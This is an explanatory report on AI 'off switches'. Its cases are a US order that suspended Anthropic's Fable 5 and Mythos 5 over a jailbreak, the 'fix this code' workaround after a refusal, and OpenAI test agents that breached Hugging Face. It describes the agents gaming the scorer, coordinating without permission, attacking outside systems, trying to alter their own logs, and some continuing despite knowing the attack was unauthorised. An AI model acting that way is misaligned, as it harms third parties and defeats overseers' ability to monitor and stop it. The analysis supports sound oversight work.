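News coverage may be one source of these pictures. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, leading AI companies pledged not to develop or deploy models whose risks they could not contain. Headlines called this a "kill switch", but the pledge was about whether to build or release a model, and it gave nobody a new way to stop one that was already running.

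Such a promise has one advantage over a switch, since a decision not to release an open-weight model may be the only control that works on it. But it is much weaker in another way, because it depends on the company to recognise the danger and keep its word. A reader who saw only the headline would have learned neither point, and might have concluded that the industry had already built the switch that voters now say they want.

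The word "escape", which appeared in coverage of an OpenAI test in July 2026, can also mislead, because it suggests an animal that has left its cage and is now somewhere else. An agent can reach computers outside its sandbox while the model's weights stay on the developer's servers, where the developer can still stop the model. Theft of the weights is harder to undo, but it does not look like an escape because the thief takes a copy and the original stays where it was. "Rogue" draws attention to disobedience and away from systems that do harm while following a criminal's instructions.

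These are arguments about what the words suggest. No count of how often "kill switch", "escape" or "rogue" appears in news about AI has come to light, so it is not known whether such language is typical. Broader studies of coverage give a mixed picture:

- Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024), in *An Alien in the Newsroom*, built an index of anxiety from 1,682 headlines in ten European and American newspapers. It measures how far they present AI as a sort of "alien" that is opaque and independent of humans. Headlines became more negative after the launch of ChatGPT.
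- Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, found a cautious tone in three leading American newspapers, which gave more attention to everyday uses than to speculative futures.
- The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a review of 30 earlier studies, most of which found largely positive coverage that concentrated on the economy.
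- The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of three newspapers in which AI's impact appeared unavoidable but its direction uncertain.

The studies cover different newspapers and periods, so they do not necessarily contradict one another. Coverage also varies by country and outlet. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compared coverage in six countries and found that news outlets prioritized different risks in different countries, as did left-leaning and right-leaning outlets within the United States. Together, these studies give little support to the idea that the press as a whole presents AI as a runaway machine.

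Experiments have also tested whether the choice of words changes people's minds. Cheng and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people who read about crime as a virus were more likely to favour rehabilitation, and less likely to favour punishment, than people who read about it as a beast. For AI, the best test so far found almost no effect. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave American adults without a background in computing a packet of articles about either language models or recommendation systems, such as those that suggest films. Some packets used human-like language, such as saying that nobody understands how the models "think", while others gave the same facts without it.

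Participants answered questions before and after reading. One set of questions dealt with loss of control, including whether, once AI systems are advanced enough, humans "may no longer be able to turn them off". For the two technologies combined, the evidence favoured no difference between the wordings on these questions. For language models alone, it was inconclusive. Another 97 people read articles about the dangers of AI, and afterwards they had a clearly more negative view of its effect on society. They also had less confidence in safety testing, but that result is less reliable because the researchers asked different questions about testing before and after.

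Hou and colleagues conclude that the content of a text may matter more than its style. Their experiment changed the wording but kept the facts the same, so the finding does not excuse the Seoul headlines. Calling the pledge a "kill switch" changes the facts reported, because it claims that a mechanism exists. The experiment also had only one reading session, so it could not show how seeing the same phrase every week for years affects people.

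### The study that is missing

Hou et al. and Field both asked whether people could turn AI off. These questions seem to be the closest that research has come to showing how the public pictures an off switch. No researchers appear to have asked which mechanism would stop a model or who would have to use it.

Such a study would not be hard to run. Researchers could describe the import firm's four settings to a representative sample: a hosted chatbot, an agent on an office computer, downloaded weights and a stolen copy. For each, they would ask what would stop the system, who could do it, and what would still be running afterwards. People should answer in their own words first, because a list of options that included "unplug the data centre" would suggest that answer. "I have no idea" should count as a valid answer, since many people may never have pictured an AI shutdown before being asked.

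The second half of the study would test whether people's picture of AI and its control affects which safeguards they want. A random half of the sample would read a short explanation of who can stop what in each setting. Everyone would then divide a fixed budget between an emergency shutdown system, protection of model weights, isolation of agents and monitoring of use. A budget would work better than asking about each proposal separately, because it would make people choose between the proposals instead of agreeing to all of them.

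If people moved money from shutdown to the security of weights after the explanation, misunderstanding would partly explain the demand for off switches. If they moved none, the demand would have some other source, such as distrust of AI companies, and better explanations would do little to change it. It would be even more useful to ask the same questions of legislators and their staff, who have to define "off switch" in law.

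## The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The closest real case to a government off switch began on Friday, June 12, 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. By midnight the company had turned both off for every customer worldwide. The AI Policy Institute's June survey, in which 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch, had ended the day before, so respondents could not have had the shutdown in mind.

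### From release to restoration

Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, are the same model with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company gave Fable strong protections against use in hacking and offered it to the public. Mythos has fewer protections, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it, to find and repair software flaws.

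The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #2*, quotes an Axios report in which a source close to Anthropic said the company had told officials the release date several times and they had not objected. Then, on Thursday evening and Friday morning, Amazon and at least five other companies called senior officials about the model. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and supplies much of its computing power. Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* repeats a Wall Street Journal account in which Amazon's chief executive met White House officials, who decided to block access, and President Trump approved the decision soon afterwards. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, S&P Global (2026) reported.

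| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| June 12, 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives the Commerce Department's letter |
| June 12, by midnight | Both models are off for everyone |
| June 26 | Commerce allows selected US organisations to use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | Commerce lifts the remaining controls |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide on its own services |

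According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the June 26 letter to clear a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. He kept the right to change the list at any time and left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the list had more than 100 names, including large companies and government agencies. Four days later, in a second letter, Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for both models. The reporters Frenkel and Swanson quote him as writing in that letter that Anthropic had taken steps with the government to address the risks.

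### How a provider cuts off access

A provider can refuse connections that appear to come from a certain country, as Anthropic says it does with China. This is broader than closing one account but narrower than withdrawing a model from everyone.

The more narrowly a provider restricts access, the more it has to know about its users. To close the right account, someone must first notice what its owner is doing, and the owner can still use someone else's login. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* reports that in April outsiders used information from a data breach to reach a restricted Mythos model. Blocking a whole country is easy to set up but easy to get around, because a virtual private network (VPN) can make a user in one country appear to be in another. Withdrawing a model from everyone requires no knowledge of the users, so it is the quickest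 option, but it also affects the most innocent people.

A withdrawal also has to reach the copies that Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer through their own cloud services. Anthropic's posts do not identify who switched off those copies on June 12. Amazon had little reason to resist, since it had raised the alarm itself. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on July 1, while the company promised to re-enable it on the three clouds "as quickly as possible".

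Businesses further down the chain may not know which model they are using. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to search their systems for any that called the suspended models indirectly, including software that automatically adopts the newest version. It also told them to check whether a vendor could keep sending requests to a suspended model unless they stepped in. If the import firm had set its invoice program to use Anthropic's latest model, the program could have switched to Fable on June 9 and then failed or fallen back on an older model three nights later, and the bookkeeper might not have noticed either change.

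### Why an order about foreigners stopped everyone

The Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign national, including those on Anthropic's staff, could use the models inside or outside the United States. It did not order a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out. The legal definition of a foreign national covers everyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful resident, as well as companies incorporated abroad. The requirement took effect immediately, and Anthropic had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

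The R Street Institute, a think tank that opposed the order, explains why a provider cannot tell which users are foreign nationals. To open an account, a user gives an email address and fills in a form that does not ask about nationality. The provider also sees the user's internet address, but this gives a rough location at best, and location does not show nationality. A foreign engineer in a San Francisco office appears to be in the same place as the American at the next desk. The provider knows even less about the people who use a business customer's account, so it could see the import firm's account but not whether the bookkeeper was Canadian.

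The legal risk is enough to explain why Anthropic shut the models off completely. Lutnick had threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in Dawn, and a single foreign user on Friday night could have put the company in breach of the order. An analysis in Tech Policy Press allows that the shutdown may also have served a political purpose. A total withdrawal certainly made the disruption the order caused visible to more people than a partial one would have.

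The June 26 arrangement avoided the problem of nationality. Commerce approved organisations rather than individuals and allowed their foreign employees access, so Anthropic could check each account against a list, which a provider can do. The arrangement took two weeks of almost daily talks to reach.

A provider that wants to cut off some users and keep the rest therefore has to find out who its users are before an emergency. The obvious model is the identity check banks run on new customers, though R Street notes that the law behind those checks does not apply to AI companies. Checking everybody would mean collecting identity documents from hundreds of millions of people, which thieves could steal. It also would not stop an American from passing Fable's answers to anyone else.

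Checks on a smaller group seem more practical. In a post after the models returned, Anthropic wrote that it expected to keep blocking riskier security work on Fable, such as testing a client's defences by breaking in, until it had better ways to limit access to "known good actors". A provider could ask only the users who want to do such work to prove who they are, and everyone else could keep using the model for ordinary work. That would not have satisfied the June order, which covered foreigners' requests of every kind, but it would allow a much narrower order next time.

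It is also unclear who should do the checking, and neither developers nor officials know where a provider's responsibility ends. Tech Policy Press reports that many developers want users and the businesses that give them access to be mainly responsible, while officials increasingly regard access itself as a transfer of technology.

### The legal route

The Commerce Department controls exports under the Export Administration Regulations, which rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The regulations cover knowledge as well as goods. If a company shows controlled chip designs to an Indian engineer in its Texas office, the law treats this as an export to India. Lawyers call this a deemed export, and it is why an export rule could apply to people who never left the United States.

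A new control normally requires a public process in which companies can comment. Commerce avoided this with an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it now needs a licence for something it could previously do without one. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department had fairly regularly sent such letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, usually about particular buyers. No earlier letter had covered every foreigner in the world.

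Bloomberg published the letter on June 16. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found it odd that Commerce had relied on a rule about military-intelligence users in a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but had restricted people from all countries. The department did not explain what such users would do with the models. It also cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technology, which an export-control expert told Reuters it had never used before.

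Four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on June 18 with twelve questions. They asked whether the department had followed the statute's requirements to consult other agencies and notify the public (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Kessler later testified that other agencies had not conducted a review and that an "is informed" letter did not require one.

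Much of the order's legality depends on whether a person who uses a model over the internet has received an export. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that calling this use an export is a considerable stretch. The user sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never sees the weights or the source code. In a 2016 rule, the department's own export bureau wrote that merely having potential access to technology is not a release of it, and the bureau has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. Rozenshtein adds that in January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, apparently because members believed the law did not already cover it. The bill is suggestive but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes legislate to settle a doubt.

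The government has two replies. One relies on distillation, in which someone asks a model many questions and trains another model on the answers. If a foreign laboratory can copy a model's abilities this way, giving it access resembles transferring the technology. But the regulations already exempt the machine-readable form of a program from the deemed-export rule, even though an engineer can use it to reconstruct something like the source code. If that possibility does not count as a release, it is hard to see why distillation should.

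The other reply, which Rozenshtein raises, is that some answers could themselves be exports. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. This argument seems stronger, but it would justify banning only certain answers, whereas Commerce required a licence for both models in their entirety. A control on the weights alone would have been the easiest to defend legally but almost useless, because it would have applied only to the company's foreign staff, including some of the people it needed to fix the problem.

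Legion LegalTech, an American Anthropic customer that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on June 23. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026), the company argued that it had a contractual right to use Fable, which was "integral to building and operating its platform", and that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers. The department lifted the controls a week later.

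In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless sets out the case for the order. If officials believe that foreigners could use a jailbreak to gain access to dangerous capabilities, the cautious course is to stop the export first and settle the technical merits later. This is a reasonable way to handle an emergency, provided somebody does settle them.

### Two accounts of the jailbreak

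David Sacks, a presidential adviser who had earlier run the White House's AI policy, gave the administration's account on X the day after the order. He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way past the guardrails that separate Fable from the hacking abilities of Mythos, and that this jailbreak made a cyberweapon operable. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Sacks wrote that the administration then acted "reluctantly" and would lift the restriction once Anthropic patched the flaw.

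In its statement on the night of the order, Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow. It said the government had provided only verbal evidence, and the method amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. The company had seen a demonstration that identified a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known.

By June 30, Anthropic had studied the report by Amazon's researchers and given a fuller account. It added a detail missing from the first statement, that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the vulnerabilities in the report. Every model Anthropic tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit.

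These tests are good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about what else the method might have enabled. The researchers had used some published vulnerabilities and some they had planted themselves, and a model that can find those may or may not find a flaw that no one else has found.

That description of the research comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and believes she was the only outside expert to read the paper. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that Fable refused when the researchers asked it to review code for security issues. They then asked it to "fix this code" and used several manual steps to turn the results into scripts that tested the repairs. She considers this ordinary defensive work and no reason for an export control. Her account calls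 for some caution because Anthropic chose her as a reader, but she also sits on one of the Commerce Department's advisory committees.

Moussouris's prediction that nobody could block this behaviour without making the model worse at defence was about half right. Anthropic trained a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests, and reported that it stopped Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupted harmless coding and debugging more often. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable passes it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could already find the same vulnerabilities, so it is hard to see what ability the fix that ended the ban took away from attackers.

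The two sides also disagree about the hours before the order. An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. Anthropic says it received a 90-minute ultimatum with no technical details, according to CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy. Anthropic also says it heard only a verbal account of the flaw, while Sacks says the company refused to patch it. These claims can both be true, because a company that hears a flaw described by phone, thinks it trivial and has 90 minutes to withdraw its main product may well say no. Raffi Krikorian, the chief technology officer of Mozilla, disagrees and concludes in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that the two claims contradict each other.

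Other reasons for the order emerged. Lutnick wrote of military-intelligence users in China and Russia. The official who spoke to Axios said the models had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own defences. A single source told Semafor that the White House had acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this in the talks about the jailbreak. These concerns need different remedies. A new classifier can deal with a jailbreak but not with a Mythos partner's close ties to China, and neither problem has much to do with whether federal agencies have patched their own computers.

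### What the shutdown cost

Anthropic said it had deployed the withdrawn models to hundreds of millions of people. Most users could switch to an older Claude model, a small loss for casual users. Businesses could take longer to switch because, as Greenberg Traurig warned, a replacement might need new testing or conflict with promises to customers.

Security experts objected most loudly. More than 80, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter on June 14 asking the government to lift the restrictions, and Techzine soon put the number above a hundred. The signatories argued that the order took a tool away from defenders while attackers could get similar abilities elsewhere. According to Krikorian, Mozilla's engineers had used an earlier version, Mythos Preview, to fix 271 bugs in a single release of Firefox. By late May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source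 projects.

Only 97 of those flaws had patches by then. Krikorian himself writes that the scarce resource is people to sort and repair the bugs. Those people had a large backlog to work through during the two weeks that approved organisations went without Mythos. The shutdown probably weakened defence, but by less than the open letter implied. The critics cite no attack that succeeded because of it.

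The argument that attackers had alternatives is fairly strong. In tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, which Krikorian cites, GPT-5.5 completed a simulated cyberattack in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the week of the ban, the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.ai also released capable models with downloadable weights. An order to Anthropic could not restrict GPT-5.5 or the Chinese models.

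The shutdown may have done the United States more harm abroad. Semafor reports that European officials and other allies were frustrated that they depended on decisions made in Washington, and CEPA concludes that this dependence leaves governments that build on American models vulnerable. R Street expects some of them to develop their own models instead. If they do, a future American shutdown order will interrupt less AI use than this one did.

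The government won concessions from Anthropic, which promised to give officials earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly and set aside computing power for government research. Having used an off switch once, the government can also influence companies without using it again. The day Lutnick partly relented, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process for reviewing new models, which Trump had set up by executive order ten days before the letter.

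### Deciding when to use the switch

The shutdown worked well technically, with less than seven hours between the letter and the shutdown. But the government could not switch the models off itself. It depended on a company that had the technical means to comply and chose to do so while disagreeing in public.

The rules for using it were much less developed. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two tests that a government might apply. The first is whether a model adds to what an adversary can already do with other tools. Under this test, Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is a strong defence and controls are rare, but officials may act too late, because nobody can take an ability back once it has spread. The second is only whether the model has a dangerous ability, which makes the comparison irrelevant and could apply to nearly every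 advanced model. Commerce did not say which test it was using, although its Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests new models and could supply the evidence for either.

The House members also asked Lutnick whether other models had the same ability, what would persuade him to lift the order, and who would decide. Krikorian complains that a single letter was enough to turn a model off, although companies go through reviews and evaluations before they turn one on. He wants a stated threshold, written reasons, a way to appeal and an independent check. Days before the order, Amodei himself had argued that the government should be able to block a dangerous model, with protection against arbitrary decisions. Rozenshtein thinks Congress has to supply the framework, and members introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July.

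#### Rating a jailbreak

Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, have begun work on one part of such a standard. Their draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale rates a jailbreak from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The rating combines scores for four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available;
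- how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on;
- how little effort it takes to turn it into a working attack;
- how easily an attacker could find out about it.

If the first score is zero, the rating is CJS-0 regardless of the others. Otherwise the assessors add up the four scores to get a provisional level, which they may raise but not lower. They might raise it if the jailbreak exposed a serious flaw in widely used software, or if nobody could block it soon. Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a notorious flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell just before then would have been severe. The same jailbreak today would rate CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

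If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's jailbreak would have scored close to zero on the first item and at or near the bottom of the scale overall. This is partly because the scale builds in the first of Hoefer's two tests, which favours Anthropic. An official who worries about dangerous abilities wherever they exist would have no reason to accept the rating. The scale also does not cover the suspicion that a China-linked group had used Mythos, since a group that gets in through an approved partner does not need a jailbreak.

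A common scale would still have given the two sides something more definite to argue about than whether the jailbreak was "serious". The idea has since spread beyond Anthropic's partners. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a similar rating system modelled on the one that security teams use for ordinary software flaws, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026). Any such system also needs people to report jailbreaks. Most AI laboratories exclude jailbreaks from the programmes through which researchers report other flaws, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. Anthropic opened a channel for reporting Fable jailbreaks after the ban, but only for those related to hacking, and the company does not pay for reports.

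Anthropic proposes to start deploying countermeasures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity rating. Its draft does not set a severity level at which a government could order a model to be switched off.

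## The OpenAI test that reached Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents in one of OpenAI's own security tests broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A provider can withdraw a model from its customers within hours, as Anthropic did in June, but that didn't help here because OpenAI was running the models itself and relied on a sandbox to contain them.

### The parts of a sandbox

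OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud that carry out a model's commands, such as editing a presentation. The model, including its weights, runs on other machines.

Sandboxes generally combine four kinds of restriction. The table shows how they would apply to the import firm's invoice agent and what each would still let through.

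| Restriction | For the invoice agent | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated processes | Its program runs apart from the firm's other files and software | Invoices going in and payment orders coming out |
| Limited network access | It can reach the bank and the model provider, but no other site | Anything it sends to those two |
| Narrow credentials | Its login can pay only known suppliers, up to a fixed sum | A small payment on a forged invoice from a known supplier |
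| Human approval | The bookkeeper confirms large payments | Whatever she approves without reading closely |

A person who has to approve hundreds of actions a day will soon stop reading them. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, therefore has a mode in which a second model reviews any action that needs extra permission, then blocks it or asks the user, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. This interrupts the user less often, but approval then depends partly on another model's judgement.

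In ordinary use, the customer sets most of these limits. The import firm chooses the computer, the login and the sum above which the bookkeeper has to approve a payment. The provider adds safety classifiers and standing instructions to the model, but it can't tell if the firm has given the agent a login with too many permissions.

When a laboratory runs its own tests, it sets the limits itself or hires a contractor to build the test environment. It also decides which of the model's usual safeguards to leave on. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that no law governed the security of such internal uses in July.

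### A test without the usual safeguards

The test, called ExploitGym, measures how well a model can break into software. In each of its 898 tasks, the model must exploit a flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI ran the test on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a more capable prototype that it never intended to release, and the prototype did most of what followed.

OpenAI deliberately turned off the classifiers that normally block hacking requests. This made sense because it wanted to measure the most these models could do, and refusals would have hidden some of their ability. But OpenAI also ran the test without the automated monitors it already used to check many models' written reasoning for signs of trouble. A monitor that only raises an alarm does not lower a model's score, so OpenAI could have kept it on. An OpenAI employee told Booth that models under evaluation ran on a separate system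 that the company did not monitor by default.

The models got past the isolation and broke into Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13. The table shows what people noticed and what they did about it, based mostly on OpenAI's own account.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the internet without permission | The significance escapes the leaders who later handle the response |
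| June 27 | A security tool flags odd network activity, and staff trace it to the test | On-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | Staff find that agents have broken into an internal service | OpenAI takes the service offline, then resumes testing on July 7 |
| By July 16 | Hugging Face detects an intruder | It removes the intruder and discloses the attack |
| July 19 | An alert flags odd activity in OpenAI's own network | OpenAI begins to stop the test |
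| July 20 | The two companies compare evidence and find that it matches | OpenAI blocks the test everywhere and discloses its part the next day |
| July 23 | OpenAI is still investigating | It reports the prototype's whole model family shut down and locks the weights |
| July 29 | OpenAI finds another version from that family in use | It shuts that version down |

Hugging Face noticed the attack first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits software that uses AI to pick out real threats from daily security alerts. Staff closed the way in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. They then used an open-weight model to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded actions, because the hosted models they tried first had refused much of the work. The intruder had reached some internal datasets, but Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models and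 datasets. The company reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing whose agents were responsible.

OpenAI did not know either, and on July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. The alert two days later concerned OpenAI's network and did not mention Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff made the connection on July 20, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved. They called Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials. In its July 21 statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is accurate but incomplete, because Hugging Face had already contained the attack by then, as Kahn and Forlini (2026) also report in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*.

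Hugging Face could protect its own servers but could not stop the agents. From July 13 to 19, the agents turned back to OpenAI's internal network and gained full control of a group of research machines. Only OpenAI could end the test, and it needed no government order or emergency switch to do so, although the AI Kill Switch Act followed before the end of July. Ending the test did require someone to notice the danger and judge it correctly. On June 27, OpenAI's staff had noticed the danger but misjudged it.

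OpenAI needed ten days from the alert of July 19 to find everything it meant to shut down, even though it was running the models itself. In an update on July 28, it announced that it had deactivated the prototype, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access to it. The next day it found the other version from the same family, which was handling only light traffic. OpenAI is now building tools that can halt tests across the company by the type of model, agent or task.

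#### Would the missing safeguards have worked?

OpenAI has since tested the safeguards that it had left off. In some experiments, a model's tendency to attack computers outside its task fell by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI normally uses for customers. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

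The monitoring estimate is probably generous, since OpenAI had improved the monitors after studying this incident. An alert also achieves little if the people who receive it let the test continue, as they did in June. A separate case that OpenAI disclosed on July 20 provides better evidence. During a limited, monitored internal rollout, a model kept looking for ways past its sandbox. OpenAI halted access, added tests and rebuilt parts of its monitoring before restoring the model on a restricted basis, IT Brief New Zealand reports. Kahn and Forlini identify it as the unreleased model that was later involved in the Hugging Face attack. If they are right, OpenAI contained the model during the monitored rollout but lost track of it in a setting it was not monitoring.

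### A sealed box or a guarded boundary

The test computers were never sealed off, although the word "sandbox" and the headlines about an escape suggest that the models broke out of a sealed box. The computers had no direct internet connection, but the models could install software through a service inside OpenAI, because many tasks need programs that are not already installed. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Booth that this permitted connection meant the environment was not truly closed off. She used to audit high-risk systems such as those in nuclear plants, where engineers often use an "air gap", physically cutting a computer off from the internet.

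A laboratory could get closer to an air gap than OpenAI did by choosing the software in advance, loading it onto the test machines and allowing no further downloads. This would slow the work and make the tests less realistic. The test machines would still have to receive the model's requests and send back results, so the gap would also have to surround the servers running the model, which are usually part of a data centre that does many other jobs.

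Most customers cannot use an air gap. An invoice agent, for example, has to reach the bank to pay an invoice, so the import firm has to decide what may cross the boundary and check what actually crosses it.

The intuitive response to an escape, as Booth's article puts it, is that "you need a stronger box." Researchers disagree about how much a stronger box will help. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* treats the incident largely as a familiar security problem with familiar remedies: isolate whatever runs code, grant few permissions and let credentials expire quickly. Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, calls focusing only on securing test environments a "losing battle." She told Sabin (2026), in *AI labs are facing an agent control problem*, that a company can strengthen its sandboxes, but its agents will be much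 more capable six months later and will look for holes just as hard.

Both seem right. The familiar remedies would make another incident like July's less likely with today's models, and a laboratory that neglects them has little excuse. But they have to stop every method an agent tries, and an agent can try thousands. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of the actions recorded at Hugging Face failed, but the rest were enough for the hack to succeed. Cotra wants models to be less inclined to cheat, and minimum standards for every laboratory.

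### Rogue AI or a narrow goal

In its July 21 statement, OpenAI described its models as "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym and said they went to extremes for "a rather narrow testing goal". PBS reported that OpenAI had said the models "went rogue", but that phrase does not appear in the statement.

Some of the evidence supports OpenAI. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of those may be impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised without permission, so the trouble was concentrated on tasks that an honest attempt was unlikely to solve. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Whenever it sent a destructive command to the company's cloud systems, it used a setting that only simulates the result.

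OpenAI invited METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour, and the findings are reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). About 1,200 agents, most of which should have been working alone, used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Within hours of finding one another, they worked out how to produce the answer to any task without solving it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make it accept those answers as honest. They also tried to alter the records of their own actions.

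The attack could not have improved the agents' scores because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not run the check they were trying to defeat.

Other details fit neither description well. Some agents dropped their own tasks and began to collect access that might be useful to the group. Some noted in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised, and a few of those carried on after another agent posted a message telling them to go ahead. Others refused to take part. "Rogue" suggests a single machine with a fixed goal of its own, and there is little evidence of that. OpenAI's phrase describes more accurately how the trouble began, but it makes the result sound too innocent. Trying to pass a test was enough to lead agents to conceal what they were doing, and such concealment is much of what people fear from a rogue AI.

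The agents' motives made little practical difference to Hugging Face, but they matter more for prevention. If impossible tasks were a large part of the cause, teaching models to report a broken task and stop should help, and OpenAI is now trying to do this. A model with hostile aims might pass that training and behave no better afterwards. In either case, the people in charge need records that the agents cannot change.

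The outside investigation covered only July 7 to 13, and the researchers had just six days on OpenAI's premises to go through more than 70,000 messages and files. They relied heavily on AI agents to read the material, including one that had taken part in the attack. Cotra told Sabin that the researchers do not believe this agent deceived them, but that they cannot confirm this.

### Disclosures by Anthropic and Meta

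OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, describes three cases among 141,006 test runs in which Claude models entered the real systems of outside organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the contractor that supplied the test environment, had left the connection open, so the models did not have to break out of a sandbox. They mostly assumed the real systems were part of the exercise.

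Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on July 23, the day its review found the first suspicious records. The earliest of the three cases dated from April, and the two organisations that Anthropic could reach had noticed nothing. An off switch could not have helped them because nobody knew there was anything to stop.

When they saw signs that their targets were real, Claude Opus 4.7 carried on, Mythos 5 reasoned about the signs and concluded again that it was in a simulation, and a newer research model stopped. Anthropic first judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models. It later also acknowledged two faults in the models, "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*. In September it disclosed a fourth case, from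 January 2026. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic's first review had missed a batch of records, which the company found while collecting material for METR.

Meta followed in early August, saying that a configuration mistake by Irregular had given a Meta model internet access during a test and that the model had exploited a flaw in another company's service, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Irregular said this was the same problem that Anthropic had disclosed. The reporter Huo (2026) said on American public radio that the cause was human error and that the model did not "escape the way we commonly think of it".

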